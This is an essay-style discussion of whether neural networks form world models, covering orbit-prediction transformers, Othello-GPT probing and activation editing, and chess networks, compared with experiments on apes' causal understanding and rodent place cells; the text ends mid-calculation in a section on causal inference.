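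Vafa and colleagues took several steps that reduce this problem. They rescaled the force vectors within each orbit, which removes the effect of mass. For the test of force strength, they revealed the true value at two moments in each test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better.

Large language models had trouble with a smaller version of the task. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the other positions were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so their failure to apply it to unlabelled numbers doesn't show that they had no representation of it.

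### Does the new test escape Povinelli's argument?

Povinelli's argument is about success, but he thinks failures can be more informative. Either kind of reasoning would produce success, but we would expect a consistent failure to transfer between tasks with the same underlying cause from first-order reasoning alone. The orbit transformer failed, and by that standard its result is some evidence that it lacks a Newtonian model, though a 2026 reanalysis of the task bears on how strong that evidence is.

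If another network passed, one of Povinelli's objections to animal experiments wouldn't apply. He can always say that a chimpanzee learned the relevant link before the test. But Vafa and colleagues make up random labels after the original training, so the network can't already have a rule connecting any cue with those labels. They also have a complete record of the training data and can check whether a sequence or solar system is new to the network, though they would still have to decide how to measure its similarity to the training data.

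On the five-position line, a network that did well on both measures would have to group sequences by position. It couldn't store a separate rule for each sequence, because there are about 3 × 10⁴³ legal sequences of 100 moves. A more compact set of rules might work, but if it correctly grouped sequences the network had never seen, it would contain the same information as a representation of position, and calling it a set of rules would be a choice of words. In this simple case, behaviour could be enough to justify crediting the network with a model of the state.

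Gravity is harder, because the oracle passed the test without containing any law of gravity. To estimate the force in a new case, it found the two most similar cases it had stored and used their forces. This worked because it measured similarity with the right variables. A network that passed might likewise have the right variables without representing gravity as a cause, or connecting the pull on a planet with the fall of an apple. A patchwork of rules about familiar-looking orbits would not be enough to pass, but a store of examples organised by mass and distance would, so Povinelli's argument still applies to gravity.

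The method also tests only for a world model that researchers have specified in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network with a Keplerian model could do badly on a test based on masses and velocities.

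## When does failure on a test show that the model is missing?

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under the demands of a particular test. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite it by panicking. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) complain that language model researchers use this distinction almost entirely to question models' successes.

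Failures need the same scrutiny as successes. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained on orbits gave poor estimates of gravitational force. It may have had no Newtonian model, or the test may have been a bad way to find one. Psychologists have already debated the same question about apes that failed tasks involving traps.

### Changing the demands of the trap task

The original trap tube required apes to push the food away from themselves, which primates find difficult. In *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave ten apes a tube that also let them rake the food toward themselves. All but one preferred to rake. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee learned to avoid the trap, and they stopped avoiding it when the experimenters turned the tube over. But the same three apes failed when they had to push the food away.

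The last result alone doesn't show that the three apes knew nothing about traps, but they may have learned a rule that worked only for raking. "Put the stick in from the side without the trap" works for an ape that rakes, but an ape that pushes from that side sends the food into the trap.

A change to the trap-table task had a larger effect. Girndt, Meier and Call (2008), in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, tested 37 apes of four species. When two rakes already lay behind two pieces of food, the apes did no better than chance at choosing the rake that would avoid the trap. When they had a single rake and chose where to insert it, about 80% succeeded on the first trial.

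A guessing ape would succeed half the time. If a proportion *k* of the apes knew where to put the rake and the rest guessed, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.8,

so *k* is 0.6. On that assumption, more than half of the apes already knew enough to avoid the trap. They may still have been using a rule they had learned earlier, but their failure with two rakes had hidden it. Perhaps apes find it hard to resist pulling a tool that is already in place.

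In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues (2009) had eight chimpanzees move food through a box with their fingers instead of a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. In several earlier studies with tools, only one or two chimpanzees had learned to avoid it. One of the eight also transferred to two tasks that had no visual cue in common.

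The researchers then used a new task to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of experience. They tested 15 chimpanzees, seven of which had experience with the earlier box, and about half of each group had to use a tool. Both not having to use a tool and having experience improved performance by a statistically significant amount.

In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, Völter and Call (2014) point out that only one of the eight inexperienced chimpanzees solved the new task, so a tool could hardly have made that group do much worse. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence that tools hamper experienced chimpanzees than that they hamper inexperienced ones.

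The evidence also suggests that the tool had not been masking knowledge of traps that the chimpanzees already had. Three of the four beginners tested without a tool failed, and the original eight chimpanzees had needed dozens of trials to learn. Removing the tool showed that chimpanzees can learn to avoid traps, which is different from understanding them at first sight.

Völter and Call tested the effect on learning with a three-level maze. Apes that used their fingers did better than apes that used a stick. The stick users didn't learn to avoid the traps, and did about as badly as apes that saw only coloured marks where the traps were and couldn't see how the traps blocked the way. But apes that had already learned the maze had no trouble with a stick.

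This may be because a beginner with a stick has to follow two relationships at once, one between the stick and the food and one between the food and the surface. Another suggestion, that a tool prevents an ape from feeling the traps, can't explain the 2009 results, because the apes in that experiment couldn't feel the traps with their fingers either.

Dogs, too, can fail a test of knowledge they seem to have. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe early tests in which an experimenter carried a reward behind a screen in a container, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, apparently because they kept track of the container instead. Later studies using several measures suggest that dogs do know that hidden objects continue to exist.

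### Coordinates as tokens

The way text is split into tokens can cause similar trouble for language models. Voudouris and colleagues explain that these models often treat common numbers such as 99 and 100 as single tokens, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward to work out. Models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

The orbit transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which stand for strips of space. Each token has an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that starts out random and changes during training. At first, the embeddings of two neighbouring strips are no more alike than those of two strips at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn which strips are close together.

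Liu and colleagues examined how well the embeddings in Vafa and colleagues' trained network reflected real positions. The best linear probe explained about 86% of the variation in the coordinates (*R*² ≈ 0.86). Since the tokens evenly cover a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), a typical error was about

(100/√12) × √0.14 ≈ 11 units,

more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues redrew a circular orbit using the embeddings, it broke up into four fuzzy clusters.

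They then trained small transformers on sine waves to see what makes such a map form. The part of the variation that the probe failed to explain closely followed the formula

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *D*⁻¹·¹⁵ *V*¹·³³,

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training data and *V* is the number of different tokens. Doubling *V* makes the unexplained part about two and a half times as large, and it takes a little more than twice as much data to make up for that. In larger experiments, cutting *V* from 7,000 to 128 improved the map dramatically, but very wide bins also make predictions less precise.

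Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity, because the law depends on distance. That seems too strong, because the embeddings are only the network's first step. Later layers must have recovered a good deal about which tokens were close together, since the network predicted positions so accurately. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept 7,000 bins and still improved a transformer's orbit forecasts by also training it to output each planet's angular momentum.

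Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the way small errors build up when a network generates a long orbit, since each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one. Tokens limit these errors because every prediction has to be one of the permitted values. With continuous coordinates, a predicted planet could end up in the sun or drift off to infinity.

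The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training, while still requiring the network to predict the true next position. This taught the network to recover from small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size. Without noise, tokens could still do better when the training set was large, as it was in the original experiment.

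### Two positions or a hundred

The network developed a precise Newtonian model only when Liu and colleagues both used better coordinates and limited its context, the number of past positions it could use. They used linear probes to look for forces and for the parameters of the ellipse, and did not repeat the fine-tuning test.

| Context | *R*² for force | *R*² for ellipse parameters | Long-range prediction |
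|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Did the shorter context remove a confound, or did it build in the answer? In *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu notes that an object with no force on it obeys *x*ₜ₊₁ = 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁. With gravity and a short time step Δ*t*, this becomes

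*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a* Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration that the sun's pull causes. A network that sees only two positions has to supply the last term to predict the next one, so accurate prediction almost requires it to work out something like force.

The requirement isn't absolute. The tightest orbits in the training data had only about 11 observations per revolution, so the time steps weren't always short enough for the formula to be accurate. Two positions can also be enough to work out an ellipse if the sun's mass and the time between observations are constant. And nothing in the setup specified that gravity weakens with the square of distance.

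Still, the two-position limit supplied an important part of Newton's theory, that a planet's present position and velocity determine what it does next. Liu and colleagues chose two positions for this reason. In their summary for a 2026 conference, they say such biases needn't contain much knowledge of the law. This is fair for continuous coordinates and noise, but less so for the two-position limit.

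Their data were also simpler than those in the original experiment. The sun stayed in one place and always had the same mass, so the force per unit of a planet's mass depended only on the planet's position, which was already in the input. Liu and colleagues don't report how well the same probes would predict force from the raw positions or from an untrained network. Without either comparison, an *R*² of 0.9 is hard to interpret, because a linear probe might get that much from almost any network that received these positions.

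The contrast between the two contexts is more convincing. The unexplained part of the force fell from about 10% to 0.1% with the same kind of probe, so the probe's power can't account for the difference. But Liu and colleagues didn't change the representation of force inside the network to see whether the predicted path would bend more sharply, so they haven't shown that the network used that representation.

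*In-context learning enables continental-scale subsurface temperature prediction from sparse local observations* (2026) describes a network that predicts underground temperatures. The researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to a variable such as uranium concentration, shifted the activations along it, and checked whether the predicted temperature rose or fell as expected from physics. A good probe reading cannot replace this check. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that, in a video-generating network, the layers where physical information was easiest to read were not the ones where interference most affected the video.

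Of Liu and colleagues' networks, the one that fitted ellipses made the most accurate long-range predictions. This supports Vafa and colleagues' broader point that training a network to predict well needn't lead it to Newton's laws. The comparison with the apes is limited, though, because a chimpanzee that solves a task with its fingers may be the same animal that failed with a stick, whereas Liu and colleagues trained new networks. Their success shows what a transformer can learn, but it doesn't settle what Vafa and colleagues' transformer had learned.

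### Did fine-tuning damage the network?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suspected that fine-tuning itself had caused the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which left the network's weights unchanged. On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was only 0.05. For Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

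Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning. The original training covered stars of many masses, but every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. In their view, fine-tuning adapted the network to these few cases and weakened its information about speed and distance. Fine-tuning only the last layer did less harm, leaving a correlation of 0.65.

Internò and colleagues call what happened "erasure", which may overstate it. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15 but did not disappear. The probe also needs better controls. Raw inputs gave a correlation of 0.45, but that baseline, at least in their experiments on fluids, uses the state at a single moment. A stronger baseline would use several successive positions, which also reveal acceleration. The probe should also have been compared with one on an untrained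 network.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to predict a simulated supernova, and all of them did badly. Linear probes on the frozen networks found little information about the supernova's energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned about energy during the test.

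Both orbit results could be right. Internò and colleagues measured what information the network contained, while Vafa and colleagues measured what it relied on when it learned something new. A network could contain good information about force but make little use of it when learning a new task. That would still be a failure, but a different one from not representing force.

### Two biases about failure

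Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence *auxiliary oversight*. The failure may have another cause, such as a demand irrelevant to the competence being tested. Hu and Frank found in 2024 that language models often seem worse at grammar when they have to say which of two sentences is better English. The models do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".

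A language model may also fail because it has too little computation available. In a 2025 example, a model had to decide whether some glow sticks or the jars meant to hold them were too big. It favoured the wrong answer after a few internal steps but the right one when it could take more. Other failures come from interference between processes. For example, a network that has learned a general method for a type of arithmetic can still make mistakes because answers it memorised earlier affect its output.

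Auxiliary oversight can also distort comparisons with people. One study found that people were better than language models at grammar in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had been given instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf call their other bias *mechanistic chauvinism*, the tendency to dismiss a successful strategy because people don't use it. A network might add numbers by a method no person would think of. If the method works for new sums as well as familiar ones, Millière and Rathkopf would call the network competent at addition, unlike a network that looked up memorised answers. Human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but they shouldn't be a requirement.

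In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu makes a similar argument about orbits. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, so a network can have a world model without solving them either. It would be chauvinistic to dismiss the network that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses just because it doesn't calculate forces. A better reason to deny that it has a model of gravity is that fitting ellipses doesn't work for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws do. Liu suggests that training on more varied tasks would encourage a network to learn the more general theory.

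### Fairer or only easier?

Someone can blame almost any failure on an auxiliary demand. Lewis and Mitchell reported in 2024 that language models did worse at analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the problems with the reordered alphabet required counting, which those models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the failure came from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. That is a good question, but answering it usually requires looking inside the system.

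A rule based on behaviour is easier to apply. A changed test is fairer if it gives systems that have the ability a much better chance of passing, without doing the same for systems that lack it. If it helps both about equally, it is only easier. Some invented figures show the difference:

| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | How strongly a pass favours having the ability | How strongly a failure favours lacking it |
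|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Fairer | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| Easier | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The last two columns compare how often systems with and without the ability would produce each result. Failing the original test is almost no evidence that a system lacks the ability, because most systems that have it fail too. Both results are more informative on the fairer test. On the easier test, failure is somewhat more informative than on the original, but passing is very little evidence that a system has the ability.

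By this rule, the single rake made the trap table fairer. An ape that ignored the trap would still have succeeded only half the time. Removing the tool from the trap box is a less clear case, because it frees a chimpanzee's attention for learning any rule, including one about what the trap looks like. All eight chimpanzees learned the task, but their success therefore doesn't show what they learned. The transfer tasks are better evidence, and only one chimpanzee passed them.

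Continuous coordinates made the orbit task fairer, since a network that fitted ellipses still gave imprecise readings of force. Limiting the context to two positions took away most of the history that makes fitting an ellipse useful, which left the network with fewer alternatives to calculating a force.

To judge the fine-tuning test, researchers need a network that they know represents force. Vafa and colleagues' oracle can't serve as one because it received the true state and had no weights that fine-tuning could disturb. A better positive control would be a transformer that takes in the same tokens as the original but is built to calculate the force before each prediction. Researchers could fine-tune it on the same small set of forces. If it also failed, the original failure would be weak evidence that the orbit transformer lacked a Newtonian model. If it passed, fine-tuning would be a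 less likely explanation for the original failure.

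## What does looking inside a network add?

Researchers can look inside a network for the steps between its input and its answer, which they would have to guess at from behavioural tests alone. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares. Each disc a player puts down must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken row, column or diagonal between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so working out the position on the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

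In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the central four, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to B4. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the trained network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

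Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without any games that began with it. The error rate of this copy on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

### Reading a board from the activations

At each point in a game, every layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 activations. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from these activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of roughly 27% on a network with random weights.

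Slightly more powerful probes, with one extra layer, did far better. They got 1.7% of squares wrong on the trained network, or about one per board, compared with 26.2% on the random one, or about 17 per board.

The random network is an important control. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board by itself should have done well on both networks. Still, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. Training might only have put the moves into a form that made this computation easier.

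*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this worry by using linear probes to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by color. These probes were 99.6% accurate. Linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%, while guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game gives 62%.

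A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

*c* = *m* × *t*.

A linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them, so it can't get *c* from a network that stores *m* and *t* separately. The more powerful probe could multiply *m* and *t*, and probably had to do little else to get *c*.

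Storing the board this way makes sense, because the same patterns of "mine" and "yours" make a move legal for either player. But it also means that a probe can do badly because it tests for the wrong description of information the network has. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the squared distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would do badly on that neuron, while one for squared distance would be perfect. Vafa and colleagues count this sensitivity as a weakness of ordinary probes, since the two descriptions of the Othello board contain the same information once you know whose turn it is.

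### Changing one square

An accurate probe shows that the board is in the activations, but the network might ignore it. To find out, Li and colleagues changed the board inside the network:

1. The network processes part of a game, and the probe reads a board from its activations.
2. The researchers pick one square, say E6, and work out which moves would be legal if the white disc there were black.
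3. They adjust the activations partway through the network until the probe reports a black disc on E6.
4. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers compare the moves the network now ranks highest with the legal moves on the edited board.

Changing a single layer isn't enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier in the game, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's old colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in each of the last five layers.

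Their method made many small adjustments at each layer. Once Nanda and colleagues had linear probes, they could replace this with one addition,

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction that stands for, say, "E6 is mine", and α sets the size of the change. They could also remove a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

Each experiment counted two kinds of errors in the network's top predictions, illegal moves that it included and legal moves that it left out:

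| Edit | Average errors if the network ignored the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can't reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

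If ten moves are legal, the researchers look at the network's top ten, so every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network made a mistake in at most 6% of cases.

Povinelli argued that an animal using a direct rule from perceptible signs to behaviour could always match one that first worked out a hidden quantity. A direct rule from lists of moves to legal next moves could likewise match Othello-GPT on every possible game. But when the board represented inside the network is edited, its predictions follow the edited board, even though the list of moves is unchanged. We would not expect this if the network used only a direct rule. Some of the edited boards cannot arise in any legal game, so no behavioural test could have presented them to the network.

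Looking inside a network is useful mainly because it can show that the network computes an intermediate quantity and then uses it, when behaviour alone can't establish this. But the Othello network's representation of the board is "causal" only in the sense that it affects the output, since it represents the current state of the game and not what makes anything happen.

### A board made by many small rules

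The edits don't show how the network gets from the moves to a board, or from the board to the legal moves. An interim report from July 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the mechanism and found many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is sometimes a mistake, because the move may not have trapped those discs, but later layers tend to correct it.

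A transformer's design may make it hard to work any other way. A person following the game would update the board after every move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers to process as many as 60 moves, so it has to combine partial estimates about many moves at once.

The report also found neurons that respond to particular patterns of discs. There are 1,036 patterns that make some move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly, and about 91% by a slightly lower standard.

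"Heuristic" seems the wrong word for this part of the network. The 1,036 patterns are the complete list, so a network that detected all of them on a correct board would never choose an illegal move. It would follow the rule of the game, written out square by square instead of once for the whole board. The rule about A4 is a better example of a heuristic, because it is often right even though it doesn't check whether the move trapped anything.

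Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether E2 is "mine". Trees with at most four questions in a row accounted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer (*R*² above 0.7).

Then they checked whether those neurons did what the trees described. For each square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move there legal. When that pattern was on the board, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 29% of cases. When the move was legal because of a different pattern, it did so in 9%. So the neurons contribute to the moves the trees link them to, but the network usually didn't depend heavily on them.

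Some other parts of the network don't look like separate rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 write-up of a bachelor's thesis, suggests that attention copies the colour of each square forward from earlier moves. Singh and colleagues accept that their trees can't describe mechanisms of this kind.

A world model and a set of heuristics don't seem mutually exclusive here, because the rules in the later layers are about the board. The trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the probe's reading of the board instead of the true one. The network seems to build a representation of the board using many local rules, some of them unreliable, and then to use that representation through many more rules.

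Othello-GPT's representation of the board also roughly meets the conditions for a learned, emergent and causal world model. A simple probe can read the board from the trained network but not from one with random weights. The output doesn't reveal the board, because different boards can allow the same moves, and editing the representation changes the network's predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who set those conditions, treat Othello-GPT as having a world model and also using brittle heuristics.

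In the endgame, the network seems to have a shortcut and to use its internal board as well. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often settled on the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probe could first read a fully correct board. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, because most of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet edits to the internal board still worked, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

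### Two games in one network

If a network has only rules about tokens, it should need new rules when the tokens change. Chawla, Hall and Lovato tested this in *MetaOthello* (2026) by training each network on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair, the second version was ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled.

A single rotation in each layer nearly aligned the probe directions for the two boards. Before the rotation, the directions for corresponding squares had a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 would be identical and 0 unrelated. Rotating one set of directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to randomly shuffled probes.

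The researchers then rotated the activations from an ordinary game and let the network continue. In all but the last layer, this made it predict the corresponding moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly.

Another pair of games had the same notation but different rules. Trapped discs changed colour in one game and disappeared in the other. Chawla and colleagues could still edit the network's representation of the board in one game with probes trained on the other, nearly as well as with probes trained on the same game. That would be surprising if the network had learned each game as a separate set of links between moves.

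The experiment somewhat resembles a transfer test, but the network had trained on 20 million games of each kind, whereas a crow that moves from the trap tube to the trap table faces a new task. The experiment shows that a network trained on both games learned a common representation of the board, but not that a network trained on only one would recognise the other.

### Wrong boards with the right moves

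Vafa and colleagues are more sceptical about Othello networks. They trained several kinds of network on the game, then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The boards produced by Mamba, a design that isn't a transformer, often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

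This is easier to reconcile with the probe results than it may seem, because small errors add up over 64 squares. If a probe reads each square correctly 99.6% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole board right only

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 77%

of the time. At the 1.7% error rate of the earlier probes, the figure is about 33%. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so the true figures may be higher, but a network can represent nearly every square and still produce many wrong boards. The networks in this experiment had also trained on one million games, not 20 million.

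The inductive bias probe results, which measure how a network learns new tasks, are harder to reconcile. On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello therefore made almost no difference to the first score and lowered the second, even though the test was designed to reward knowledge of the board. Training did make networks of the other designs better at treating the same board alike.

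The test used only the first ten moves of a game, and it involved fine-tuning, which can disturb a network. But the result fits the simple explanation that a network can rely on the board to predict legal moves without relying on it to learn something else. The edits show only that the network relies on the board to predict legal moves. For a world model to help with new tasks, the network would also have to rely on it when learning them.

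Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different method. They object that probes can pick up accidental correlations, and that using a separate probe for each square reveals little about how the network organises the board as a whole. So they trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and looked for a simple map from one model's activations to another's. In some cases they could match two models' activations with up to 99% accuracy, without specifying in advance which activations belonged together.

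The similarity between the networks' activations has been presented as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. That seems generous, since the networks learned from the same games and the same tokens, and their activations could be similar because they had learned similar heuristics. The comparison also doesn't show that either network uses what they share, whereas the earlier experiments showed use by editing activations.

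Another result in the same paper suggests that keeping track of a position may be easier for these models than working out what it will become. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between about 3% and 6%. That rate would have been below 0.2% if the second move had been as easy as the first.

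### What probes and edits can miss

Othello is one small game, and success there doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. 

Chess is a harder case. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and then played against them, choosing legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. They provoked one in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games.

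Balogh and Jelasity also chose moves that led to positions where a probe misread the board. If the networks relied on the board that the probe read, these positions should have produced more illegal replies than usual. For the networks trained on random games, choosing moves this way produced fewer illegal replies than choosing them at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board that the probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves.

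They took their readings from the last layer, though, where a network may already have turned the board into a choice of move. The Othello-GPT edits covered several layers. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites an opposite result for chess, in which Mei and colleagues shifted the predicted moves by editing the pieces that a probe had found. Whether a network uses a readable board seems to depend on the network and on where researchers look, so they have to check each time.

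Other controls test the probe itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers train a probe on randomly assigned labels, for example one for each word in a vocabulary. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them accurately has learned them itself. A probe is more convincing if it does well on the real property and badly on the random labels. But a probe can pass this check by finding information that the network never uses.

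Even editing a network's internals may fail to rule out all but one explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper reports several algorithms that passed strict causal tests as explanations of this network, and several places in the network where each algorithm could be.

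So Povinelli's problem can also arise inside the network, though in a milder form. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The Othello edits tested specific predictions on thousands of positions, so fewer rival explanations fit the results. But large edits could push a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that changing all eight layers at once may do too much.

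### Large language models

Researchers know the correct Othello board for every list of moves, but nobody can write down the correct state of the world for every piece of text. Researchers who study large language models therefore tend to look inside them for representations of small worlds.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests models on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A model reads observations from which it could infer the graph, then does a different task on the same graph. The researchers use linear probes to look for a representation of the graph inside the model, then edit that representation to see whether the model's predictions change. Their central finding is that a few worked examples get models to use such representations, which implies that a model can have a representation without using it. If an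 edit doesn't change the predictions, the prompt may therefore be part of the reason.

According to the subtitle of *Lagged Coupling* (2026), internal representations "become readable before they become causal". If this holds generally, a probe can detect a world model before the network starts to rely on it.

Language models also represent things that aren't yet in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model writing a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhyme words were already active, and these shaped the line. This is evidence against the idea that the model only ever works out the next word, but planning a rhyme is very different from having a model of support or force.

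### Neural evidence in animals

Neuroscientists found maps in animals' brains long before anyone probed a transformer. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. In 2005 another team described grid cells in a neighbouring region, each of which is active when the animal is at any of several regularly spaced points. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite both as examples of a function from neural activity to some aspect of the world. A probe also provides such a function.

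In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues made a kind of edit to mice's representation of their location, using light to activate place cells as the mice ran along a virtual track. When the researchers activated cells for the place where the mice normally got a reward, the mice tended to lick for it in the wrong place. As with Othello-GPT, the behaviour changed to match the altered representation even though the surroundings stayed the same.

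Place cell recordings support the view that rodents represent where they are, rather than only learning which turn leads to food. They have contributed much less to the dispute over causal understanding. A place cell gives information about a state, the animal's position, and an accurate map of a trap tube needn't include the fact that unsupported food falls. The dispute is also mainly about apes and crows, and neither side bases its case on recordings from their brains.

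Recordings alone wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose some of a chimpanzee's neurons became more active whenever it lifted something heavy. They might represent weight, or only the effort of lifting, which Povinelli counts as first-order. If the same neurons also responded to the dent a heavy object makes and the noise it makes on landing, and if activating them changed how the chimpanzee chose a hammer and how it braced itself to lift, that would be good evidence, stronger than transfer tests can provide, that the chimpanzee has a single estimate of weight rather than many separate links.

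## Does the system distinguish what it causes from what it observes?

When researchers edit Othello-GPT's board or activate a mouse's place cells, they know what produced the change, so they learn more than they would by watching. An animal is in the same position whenever it acts. If a rat makes a tone sound by pressing a lever, the tone is no evidence that its usual cause has occurred. A learner that only tracks which events go together has no reason to treat this tone differently from one it didn't produce, so psychologists have used the distinction as a test of causal understanding. Unlike the trap tube, this test doesn't require an animal to know about holes, surfaces or gravity.

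### One light with two effects

Suppose a light comes on in 20% of trials. When it does, a tone follows 90% of the time and food follows 80% of the time. When it doesn't, the tone sounds 10% of the time and food never comes. The tone and the food have no effect on each other.

A rat hears the tone. The light and the tone occur together in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of trials, and the tone occurs without the light in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. So the light was on in 18 of every 26 trials with a tone, and

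P(food | tone) = (18/26) × 0.8 ≈ 0.55,

where the vertical bar means "given that".

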